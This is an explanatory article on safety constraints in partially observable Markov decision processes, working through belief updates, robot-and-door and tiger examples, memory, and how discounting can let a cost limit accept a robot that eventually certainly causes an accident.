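# Safety constraints in partially observable Markov decision processes

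## What is a Markov decision process, and what changes when the state is hidden?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that changes partly by chance. At every step the agent observes the state of the world, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the same except that the agent can't see the state directly. It gets only observations, such as sensor readings, which may be wrong or incomplete. Engineers and computer scientists use both models for robot navigation, machine maintenance, factory control and other problems in which a decision made now changes the choices available later.

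A safety constraint is a requirement on the agent that is separate from the reward, such as never hitting anyone or keeping expected damage below a set limit. These constraints usually concern the true state of the world. Whether a robot hits someone depends on where that person is standing, whatever the sensor reported. In an MDP, the agent can check the state against the constraint before each action, but in a POMDP it can't because the state is hidden, and this causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

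### States, actions and rewards

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a finite MDP with four parts. S is a finite set of states, and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R gives the expected immediate reward R(s, a) for taking that action. The agent always knows which state it is in when it acts, though it may be very unsure what its action will do.

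The process is Markov because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this Markov property as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Whoever writes the model has to choose a state that meets this requirement. For a rolling cart, position alone is not enough, because where the cart goes next also depends on how fast it is moving, but position and speed together may be enough.

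A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a table with one action per state, though it may also give probabilities over actions. Comparing policies takes a score for a whole run, and the usual score is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes each later reward count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Any single return depends on luck. The value function of a policy averages the luck out: for each state s, it gives the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Murphy (2024), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, points out the recursion inside the definition, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. The return from now on is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step on. Take expectations on both sides, let the agent choose the best action in every state, and the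 result is the Bellman equation for the optimal value function V:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. There is one such equation per state, and for γ below 1 the whole set has exactly one solution. An agent that has V needs no further planning, since in each state it can take whichever action attains the maximum. Kaelbling and colleagues credit the operations researcher Ronald Howard with the proof that, when the run has no fixed end, some policy that never changes over time is optimal from every starting state.

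### A two-state example

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example to which the equation can be applied. A battery-powered robot collects empty cans in an office. The only states are the battery's two distinguishable levels, high and low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the battery returns to high.

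Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols, so we assume values here. A successful search earns 2.4 on average, waiting earns 1, and γ is 0.8. Searching on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.75, and searching on a low battery drains it with probability 0.5. We guess that the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Recharging earns nothing and leads to the high state, so V(low) = 0.8 × V(high). Searching gives V(high) = 2.4 + 0.8 × [0.75 × V(high) + 0.25 × V(low)]. The two equations yield V(high) = 10 and V(low) = 8. We can confirm the guess by comparing every action, assuming the robot follows this policy afterwards.

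| Battery | Action | Expected reward now | Reward now plus discounted future |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 2.4 | 2.4 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8) = 10 |
| High | Wait | 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 |
| Low | Search | −0.3 | −0.3 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10) = 6.9 |
| Low | Wait | 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

No alternative beats the guessed policy in either state, so its values solve the Bellman equation. On a low battery the best action is to recharge, although waiting gives a higher immediate reward. With only one step left, the robot should wait, but with two steps left, recharging is already better (1.92 against 1.8). Value iteration, a common way to solve the equation, extends this calculation by finding the best values for one remaining step, then for two, and so on until the values settle.

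The mathematics comes from operations research, the study of decisions in industry and logistics. Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) set out a general theory of decisions made in stages. His *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), written at the RAND Corporation, analysed an undiscounted version of the equation above, motivated by the problem of maintaining a production machine. Applications soon followed. Howard (2002) recalled using a model with about 50 states to plan catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears. The optimal policy gave up some immediate profit to reach better states later, and its predicted gain of a few percent was worth several million dollars a year. Sears kept the work proprietary, so Howard's 1960 book on the method had to use artificial examples.

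### Hiding the state

Kaelbling and colleagues turn an MDP into a POMDP by adding a finite set of observations, Ω, and an observation function, O. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought the world to state s′. The states still follow T, and the agent still tries to maximise expected discounted reward, but it has to do so from the observations. Definitions differ slightly. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), for instance, lets the observation depend on the state alone and lists the probabilities of the starting states as a separate part of the model. The MDP is then the special case in which every observation reveals the state.

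Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to work by Shiryaev and Dynkin on controlling random processes with incomplete information, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. The most familiar early reference is Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, from control engineering. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed how to compute optimal policies when a fixed number of steps remains, again using machine maintenance as the example. The model reached artificial intelligence about two decades later, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, proposed it as a formal basis for planning.

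None of these definitions treats safety separately, so if an action does harm, the modeller subtracts something from the reward. Kaelbling and colleagues do this in their tiger problem, now a standard test case. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. With one decision left, opening a door is better than listening whenever the chance of meeting the tiger is below 10%, because at exactly 10% the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. The agent therefore tolerates a risk of up to 10%, a limit the modeller set only indirectly, through the three rewards.

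To express safety constraints, researchers therefore usually add a second signal to the model, the cost C(s, a), which measures harm or the use of a limited resource and is kept separate from the reward. Costs add up over a run just as rewards do, so a policy has an expected total cost as well as an expected return. The designer can then limit the cost directly, without first deciding how much reward to subtract for an injury.

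### A person behind a door

A robot is in front of a closed door that opens away from it. With probability 0.1, a person is standing on the other side, and that person does not move. The robot can open the door and go through, which earns a reward of 10, or take a longer route, which earns 4. Either choice ends the run. The robot can also look, which earns nothing and uses a step. Opening the door onto a person has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0.

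| Action | Reward | Cost if the space is occupied | Cost if the space is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Go round | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Look | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the door is made of glass, so the robot can see the person. This is an MDP with two starting states, occupied and clear, plus a final state for the end of the run. Looking changes neither starting state. If only the reward counts, the best policy is to open the door in both states, since opening earns 10 and going round earns 4. That policy has an expected cost of 0.1. If the cost must be zero, the best policy is to open the door when the space is clear and go round when it is occupied. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The safety requirement lowers the expected reward by only 0.6, because the robot takes the detour only when the space is occupied.

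If the door is solid, the robot can no longer see which of the two states it is in, but the states, transitions, rewards and costs stay the same. When the robot looks, a sensor returns "occupied" or "clear", and it is right 80% of the time in either state. We also assume that, given the true state, each reading errs independently of the others. This assumption fails if the same draught or thick panel spoils every reading, because the errors then repeat. The modeller would have to include the draught or panel in the state.

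The robot can no longer follow the zero-cost policy from the glass door, because that policy depends on something it cannot see. The nearest substitute is to look once and trust the reading. The sensor returns "clear" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the expected reward is 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 4 = 8.44. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the probability that someone is there and the sensor misses them. The lost reward comes from false alarms, which send the robot on a needless detour in 18% of runs. Missed detections raise the reward slightly, because the robot collects 10 instead of 4 in those runs, so a designer who tracked only the reward would not notice the problem.

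The robot may not see anything wrong either, because reward and cost depend on the true state and the agent does not observe them in the formal model. Monahan's list of the data available for a decision contains the initial probabilities, the observations and the past actions, but no rewards. In the tiger problem, the two possible observations are equally likely after a door is opened, so they give no information about what was behind it. This does not matter there, because the tiger moves to a random door after each opening. It does matter for a delivery robot that pushes through the same kind of door all day. Unless the modeller adds an observation for the bump, the robot collects its reward of 10 every time but cannot tell which trips hurt someone, so it cannot keep within a limit on harm by counting the harm so far.

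### Why the latest observation is not enough

If a robot in an office building treated its newest reading as the state and used methods for MDPs, it would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues reject this approach for that reason. Murphy calls the underlying problem perceptual aliasing and gives the example of an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Choosing at random among several actions helps a little, since the robot then at least avoids repeating one mistake forever.

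Observations generally lack the Markov property. Suppose the robot at the solid door has looked twice and the second reading was "clear". If readings were Markov, the first reading would not affect the probabilities for the third. But a third look returns "occupied" with probability 0.20 if the first reading was "clear" and 0.26 if it was "occupied". The difference is much larger for the expected cost of opening the door, which is the quantity a safety constraint limits. After two "clear" readings, that cost is about 0.007. After "occupied" and then "clear", the two readings cancel out and the expected cost is 0.1, the same as before the robot looked. A policy that uses only the last reading has to treat these two situations alike, though the expected cost is more than fourteen times as high in one as in the other.

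The hidden state does have the Markov property. If a person is there, the next look returns "occupied" with probability 0.8 and opening the door incurs a cost of 1, whatever the earlier readings were. The past matters to the robot only because it provides evidence about a state the robot cannot see.

One remedy is to base decisions on the history of all observations and actions so far. The history trivially has the Markov property because it contains all the information the agent has had to go on. But it never stops growing, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes. Ten looks at the door can produce 1,024 different sequences of readings, and a policy needs an action for each. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) calls this growth by its established name, the curse of history.

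A short summary can sometimes replace the full history. Bellman's 1957 model of a machine was an ordinary MDP even though the machine had failures that the operator could not see. The model's state recorded, for each possible source of trouble, how many items the machine had produced since someone last inspected that part. The operator always knew these counts, and the probability of a hidden failure depended only on them. For POMDPs in general, the belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history, serves as this summary.

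## What does the agent act on if it cannot see the state?

In principle, the agent acts on its belief, though in practice it often acts on a substitute. A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. For the robot at the solid door, the belief can be written as a single number, the probability that a person is on the other side. This probability starts at 0.1 and changes with each reading.

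### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It first works out where the action may have taken the world. The probability of landing in s′ is the sum over all s of T(s, a, s′) b(s). It then weights each s′ by the probability of receiving o there and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

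The denominator is the total probability of receiving o, which is the numerator summed over every s′.

In the door example, looking does not change whether a person is there, so the update needs only the weighting step. If the sensor returns "clear", the weight on "occupied" is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the weight on "clear" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The weights sum to 0.74, so the new probability that a person is there is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.027.

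| Readings so far | Probability of a person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Clear | 0.027 |
| Clear, clear | 0.0069 |
| Occupied | 0.31 |
| Occupied, clear | 0.10 |

The odds that someone is there start at 1 to 9. An "occupied" reading is four times as likely when someone is there, so it multiplies the odds by four, and a "clear" reading divides them by four. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number of "occupied" and "clear" readings, so the 1,024 possible sequences of ten readings lead to eleven beliefs.

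When the state can change, the sum over T also affects the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four squares in which the third from the west is the goal and the other three look identical. A step east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares, steps east and doesn't see the goal. Its belief over those squares, from west to east, should then be 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such step, it should be 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though every square it has seen looked the same.

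All of this depends on T and O being right. If the door sensor were correct only 60% of the time, the probability of a person after two "clear" readings would be 0.047, but the robot would still compute the table's figure of 0.0069, which is almost seven times too low.

### A POMDP as an MDP over beliefs

The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the evidence the past provides about the hidden state. Two histories that lead to the same belief, such as "occupied, clear" and no reading at all, therefore give the same probabilities for all later observations, rewards and costs under any plan the agent might follow.

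The update formula needs only the old belief, the action and the new observation, so beliefs have the Markov property that observations lack. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. From a belief of 0.1, looking leads to 0.027 with probability 0.74 and to 0.31 with probability 0.26. The reward for an action is its average over the hidden states, Σ b(s) R(s, a). Costs average in the same way, so the expected cost of opening the door is the probability of a person. A belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the average is the reward the agent should expect, although Kaelbling and colleagues admit that it looks strange to reward an agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is therefore optimal for the POMDP.

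If the robot kept only the most probable state and acted as if it were certain, it would open the door without looking, because "clear" is the most probable state from the start. It would then hit someone in one run out of ten.

The belief MDP has infinitely many states, because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so no table can list a value for each. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* showed that finitely many linear functions are enough to represent the optimal values when a fixed number of steps remain. A plan for those steps is a tree that starts with an action and has a branch for each observation, leading to the next action. Each plan has an expected value in each hidden state. Its value at belief b is the average of these values weighted by b, which is a linear function of b. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value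 at its current belief. Since there are finitely many plans, the optimal value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

Suppose the designer subtracts 100 from the door's reward for hitting a person, the same penalty as in the tiger problem, and that rewards are not discounted. With two steps left, one of these three plans is optimal.

| Plan | Value if occupied | Value if clear | Value at belief b | Best when b is |
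|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | −90 | 10 | 10 − 100b | below 0.016 |
| Look, then open on "clear", go round on "occupied" | −14.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 − 23.6b | 0.016 to 0.20 |
| Go round now | 4 | 4 | 4 | above 0.20 |

Three lines give the optimal value at every possible belief. With two steps left, the tiger problem has 27 plans, and five of them are enough to give the optimal value at every belief. The number of candidate plans grows very fast with the number of steps, which is one reason POMDPs are computationally hard to solve. If the run has no fixed end, the value function is still convex, but it may need infinitely many linear pieces.

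### What a look is worth

At a belief of 0.1 and with no chance to look, the robot should go round, for a value of 4. Having one look available raises the value to 8.8 − 2.36 = 6.44, a gain of 2.44, although looking itself earns no reward. A second look raises the value to 7.08. If looks were free and unlimited, the value would approach 9.4, the reward the robot could earn safely at the glass door.

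The expected belief after a look, though, is still 0.1, since 0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.31 ≈ 0.1. A look helps only if the robot would act differently after the two readings, so the gain comes from the kink in the value function, where the best action changes. With one step left, opening is better than going round when the probability of a person is below 0.06, and the two readings put the belief on opposite sides of that point. A robot that starts at 0.5 gains nothing from a single look, because even a "clear" reading leaves its belief at 0.2 and it still goes round.

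Without the penalty, opening is the better choice in both states, so no reading could change the decision and looking has no value. All of the value of looking at this door comes from preventing harm, so an agent trained only on the reward has no reason to look.

In the tiger problem, the best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it about 97% confident. Kaelbling and colleagues also tried a version in which listening is right only 65% of the time. There the agent needs a lead of five, which makes it about 96% confident. Both agents can track this lead with a small counter instead of computing probabilities as they run. Kaelbling and colleagues derived these counters automatically from the solution over beliefs, but they note that no bound on the size of such a controller is known in advance.

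### Policies without memory

The simplest alternative to a belief is a memoryless policy, which bases each action only on the last observation and so cannot distinguish one "clear" reading from two in a row.

Without memory, the robot earns less reward under the same cost limit. Suppose the designer allows an expected cost of 0.004. A robot that can remember one reading looks twice, opens only if both readings were "clear", and otherwise goes round. Its expected cost is exactly 0.004 and its expected reward is 7.48. A memoryless robot that opens on "clear" has an expected cost of 0.02, five times the limit. It can reduce this to 0.004 by going round on "occupied" and randomising on "clear", opening with probability 1/6 and looking again with probability 5/6. This robot may look as often as it likes, but its expected reward is only 6.18, the most any memoryless policy can earn at that cost.

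The loss from confusing just two states can be arbitrarily large. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan construct a problem with two states that look the same. In each state, one of two actions earns R and switches the state, while the other loses R, and R can be as large as one likes. An agent that sees the state earns R at every step. A fixed memoryless policy earns R at most once and then loses R at every later step, and one that tosses a coin averages zero. Alternating the two actions earns R at every step after the first, but requires one bit of memory.

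According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable domains, though finding the best one is NP-hard.

### Substitutes for an exact belief

Computing an exact belief requires a list of the hidden states and correct values for T and O. Often nobody has these, and the list of states may be far too long to work with. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses the game Battleship as a benchmark. The game has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ states even before counting the ways to place the ships.

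One substitute is a finite window, which keeps the last few observations and actions and drops the rest. A window of two readings can distinguish one "clear" from two, but not two from three. How much this matters depends on how long readings remain informative. If people kept walking past the door, a reading from ten steps ago would provide little information about the present. The person in the example never moves, so old readings remain good evidence, and the window discards them. Researchers have proved bounds on the resulting error for some problems.

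A recurrent neural network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers and recomputes it at each step from the previous list and the new observation. This has the same form as the belief update, except that training sets the rule and nobody has to write down the states. But training for reward favors information that helps earn reward, so the list may not include the probability that a person is present. Sometimes the network doesn't even learn what it needs to earn reward. Allen and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent agents on RockSample, a task in which an agent with a noisy sensor looks for valuable rocks. In the larger of two versions, the agents soon learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never did better.

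Predictive state representations (PSRs) avoid hidden states. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) describes the state as a set of predictions for tests. A test is a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A few core tests can be enough, because the predictions for all other tests can be computed from theirs. In a linear PSR, each of these other predictions is a weighted sum of the core predictions, with fixed weights.

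At the door, the predicted probability that the next look will return "occupied" is 0.2 + 0.6b. It is 0.26 at the start, 0.216 after one "clear" reading and 0.204 after two. This prediction carries the same information as the belief, in a form that one can check against later readings. Linear PSRs can also model more systems than POMDPs can. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, attribute this to the PSR weights, which may be negative, unlike the probabilities that update a belief. However, a PSR predicts observations, and in this model opening the door on a person produces no special observation. A PSR learned from the robot's own records would therefore predict the sensor well but contain nothing about injuries, unless someone supplied the costs during training.

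### Testing whether a representation is Markov

A designer who uses one of these substitutes wants to know whether it keeps enough of the past. Allen and colleagues call a representation Markovian if, given the current action, it predicts the next reward and the next representation as well as the whole history would. Checking this directly would require modelling whole histories, so their test, the lambda discrepancy, compares two estimates of value instead.

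The first estimate, Monte Carlo, averages the full returns that followed an observation. The second, one-step temporal difference learning, adds the immediate reward to the current estimate for whatever observation comes next. This shortcut assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant, so it is sound only if observations are Markov. A parameter λ blends the methods, with λ = 0 for the one-step estimate and λ = 1 for Monte Carlo. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values computed with two different settings of λ:

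Λ = ‖ Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂ ‖

The T-maze used by Allen and colleagues shows why Monte Carlo and one-step value estimates can differ. The agent sees a blue or a red square, walks down a uniform corridor and has to turn up or down at the end. Blue means that the goal is up, and red means that it is down. Suppose a policy turns up two times out of three regardless of the colour, the goal is worth 1 and the wrong arm 0, and there is no discounting. Monte Carlo then gives blue a value of 2/3 and red a value of 1/3. The one-step method estimates each colour's value from the value of the corridor, which looks the same in both cases and has an average value of 1/2, so it gives both colours 1/2. Singh and colleagues had already identified this error as a fault of one-step learning, and Allen and colleagues used the resulting gap to detect partial observability.

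The paper proves that the discrepancy is zero for every MDP, and that if any policy shows a discrepancy in a given problem, almost every policy does, so a designer doesn't have to search for one. The proof leaves a gap for problems in which no policy shows a discrepancy, such as the paper's Parity Check. In that problem, the agent sees two colours in turn and then has to choose according to whether they match. Each observation by itself has an expected return of zero, and both methods agree on that, so the test finds no discrepancy even though the agent clearly needs memory. Adding a single randomly set bit of memory was almost always enough to produce a discrepancy.

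The measure also works as a training signal. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent agent two value estimates with different λ and penalised the difference between them, which pushes the memory towards being Markov. Over 30 runs on each of four large problems (Battleship, a partially observable Pac-Man and two sizes of RockSample), this agent outperformed both an ordinary recurrent agent and a memoryless one. On small classic problems the penalty helped little, since the ordinary recurrent agent was already close to optimal.

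The comparison so far uses only reward, so it can miss hidden information that matters for safety. Suppose both arms of the T-maze gave the same reward, but one led to an injury, and the starting colour determined which one. Without discounting, all reward values would be equal and the discrepancy would be zero, even though the agent would need to remember the colour to avoid the injury. A designer with a safety constraint should run the same comparison on costs.

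### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The classical theory shows that an agent can act optimally with a belief. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, points out that this leaves open whether the agent needs a belief or could do as well with a quite different mechanism. If an agent could perform well only by tracking the hidden state, good performance would be evidence that the information a safety constraint needs is somewhere inside the agent.

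Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind for environments the agent can see fully. The environment must be finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other, and the agent must follow a deterministic policy. It must also be general: for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

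√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. In both, it tries an action n times, but the first goal requires a certain result at most k times and the second requires it more than k times. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first, and the value of k at which it switches indicates how likely the result is. The proof requires only that the agent do well on goals like these. The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Nayebi gives a thermostat as an example of such an agent.

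The theorem's requirements are strict, but the extraction seems to work even when they are not met. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound uninformative, but the recovered model was still accurate on average as long as the agents performed well on average.

For safety, the problem is rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound keeps the estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 within 0.075 of the true value. For a transition probability of 0.01, the allowed error is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the bound while holding no information about a one-in-a-hundred accident.

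Richens and colleagues left hidden states as an open question. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to hidden states and randomised policies, provided that δ is below one half. The extension even covers an agent that receives the same observation in every state. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. After the first choice, it can wander at random and will eventually make all its attempts, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. So the theorem shows that the agent knows how the world tends to behave, but not that it has any idea which state it is in now, which is what the robot at the door needs. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

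Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to the belief by using bets on observations. The agent is given a sequence of actions and an outcome, and bets on whether the outcome will follow. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up. Only the average regret over the bets has to be small, so the agent may do badly on some of them. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the outcome has probability at least ½ + m after one and at most ½ − m after the other. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories has to bet the same way each time, so it must choose the less likely side after one of them. If all the bets are of this kind, its average regret is at least 2m / (1 + 2m).

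After three "occupied" readings in a row at the door, the next reading has a 73% chance of being "occupied". After "clear, clear, occupied", the chance is 22%. Both histories end in "occupied", and an agent that confuses them has a regret of at least 0.31 on this bet, so an agent needs to remember earlier readings to perform well here.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has the memory the safety constraint needs. The probability of a person is 0.027 after one "clear" reading and 0.0069 after two, a difference of about 0.02. No bet on future readings can change its probability by more than that between the two histories, so m can't exceed 0.01, and the regret that the theorem guarantees for confusing them is at most about 0.02. An agent could therefore pass almost any practical test of this sort while treating the two histories alike, even though the expected cost is about four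 times as high after one reading as after two.

Nayebi also proves that even perfect play on such bets doesn't in general reveal the underlying probabilities, only whether they are above or below one half. If the agent has to compare each outcome with lotteries at K evenly spaced odds, its choices reveal the probability with a mean squared error of at most twice its average regret plus 1/(4K²). With perfect play and K = 50, the typical error is at most 0.01. The two histories at the door differ by 0.012 in their prediction for the next reading, so 50 lotteries would barely separate them. An average regret of just 1% raises the bound on the typical error to 0.14.

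## What does discounting do to a safety limit?

Even an agent with an excellent memory can be dangerous if its safety limit adds up costs in the wrong way. In the door example, adding them up was easy because one decision ended the run. A delivery robot that works for months needs a rule for weighing harm now against harm later, and three rules are common. The finite-horizon total sums the cost over a fixed number of steps. The long-run average is the average cost per step as the number of steps grows without bound. The discounted total multiplies the cost at each step t by γᵗ, as the return does with rewards, and sums the results over all steps.

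Suppose one robot bumps into somebody at each of its first ten steps and never again, while another bumps into somebody at every hundredth step for as long as it runs. Each bump has a cost of 1.

| Criterion | Ten bumps at the start | One bump every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 1,000 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Total over 10,000 steps | 10 | 100 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.58 |
| Long-run average per step | 0 | 0.01 |

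The second robot looks about sixteen times safer than the first when measured by the discounted total, even though only the second keeps hurting people.

### Why discount at all?

One reason to discount is that it keeps the sums finite. Without discounting, an endless run can accumulate an infinite total cost, and two policies with infinite totals can't be compared by those totals. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

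Discounting also makes it possible to solve the Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly. Suppose two guesses at the value function differ by at most d in any state, and both are updated with the equation. The immediate rewards are the same for both, so the guesses differ only in the discounted future, and after the update they differ by at most γd. An update that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction, and repeating it brings every starting guess closer to the same solution, which is why value iteration works. At γ = 0.99, the error takes about 230 updates to shrink tenfold. At γ = 1, this argument does not establish convergence. The same argument applies when the states are beliefs, so it covers POMDPs too.

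The third reason is that γ can be interpreted as the probability of continuing after each step. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, it is still running at step t with probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total up to the random stop therefore equals the expected discounted total of a process that never stops. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is called the effective horizon, and it is also relevant to how much memory a learning agent needs. Steps beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, but 37% of the total weight falls after step 100. By step 500 the weight of a single step has fallen to about 0.007.

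An endless cost can therefore have a smaller discounted total than a short one. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes six positions in a row with a goal at one end. Walking to the goal from the other end costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps and nothing afterwards, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the totals are 15 for walking and infinity for staying put. At γ = 0.9 they are 11.4 and 10, so the optimal agent stays put.

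### A limit that certain failure can meet

Now suppose a robot has a probability p = 0.001 of a serious accident at every step, and the accident costs 1, once. The accident happens at step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗp and has weight γᵗ. Summing over all t gives the expected discounted cost:

p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For γ = 0.99 this is about 0.091, so the robot meets a limit of 0.1. But its chance of an accident within 1,000 steps is about 63%, and if it keeps running, it is certain to have one eventually.

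| γ | Effective horizon | Expected discounted cost | Within a limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.091 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.91 | No |

The robot is the same in every row. The figure of 0.091 is the probability of an accident before a random stop that comes after 100 steps on average. It would be the right number to limit if the owner retired robots at random at that rate. But γ is usually chosen for another reason, such as keeping training stable, and then the limit applies to a different risk from the one the owner cares about. Discounting also makes a late accident count less against the limit. If the agent tracks how much of its discounted budget remains, it has to divide the remainder by γ at each step, so the budget for later harm grows.

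### Converting a limit on failures

A designer who wants at most a 10% chance of an accident in the first 1,000 steps can still use a discounted limit, if it is low enough. Any accident in that period has a weight of at least γ⁹⁹⁹. The probability of an accident is therefore at most the discounted cost divided by γ⁹⁹⁹, so a limit of 0.1 × γ⁹⁹⁹ is low enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which the limit is δγᵀ for a maximum failure probability δ and a last step T.

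At γ = 0.99 the converted limit is about 0.0000044. A robot with a constant risk per step and exactly a 10% chance of an accident in 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.0104. The designer would accept this robot, but its cost is about 2,400 times the converted limit. At this γ, any limit high enough to accept it would also accept a robot that is harmless for 999 steps and then has an accident with probability one half, since the second robot's discounted cost is only 0.00002.

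Mestres and colleagues also calculate the guarantee without the tightening. If the designer spreads the 10% evenly over the 1,000 steps and discounts this allowance along with the cost, the guarantee weakens from 10% to about 17% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. They nevertheless trained their humanoid robot and drone with γ below 1, because this worked better in practice. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) has a similar lemma, in which the discounted limit is a safe substitute for a given risk level only if γ is high enough and the horizon short enough.

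The conversion is exact in a few cases. If the risk per step is known to be constant, a 10% chance over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted limit of 0.0104. A limit of zero also converts exactly, because every weight γᵗ is positive and the discounted cost can be zero only if the probability of an accident is zero at every step. But no positive discounted limit can enforce a limit on the chance of *ever* failing, because a policy could wait until the weight is below the discounted limit and then fail for certain.

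### Limits without discounting

The simplest alternative is to fix a horizon and add up the cost without discounting. If an accident adds a cost of 1 and is counted only once, the expected total is the probability of an accident within the horizon, which is 0.63 over 1,000 steps for the robot above. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of this kind and notes that it restricts the average over runs, so a single run may still exceed it. Someone has to choose the horizon, and the total leaves out any harm after the last step. The best action also depends on how many steps remain, as it did for the can-collecting robot.

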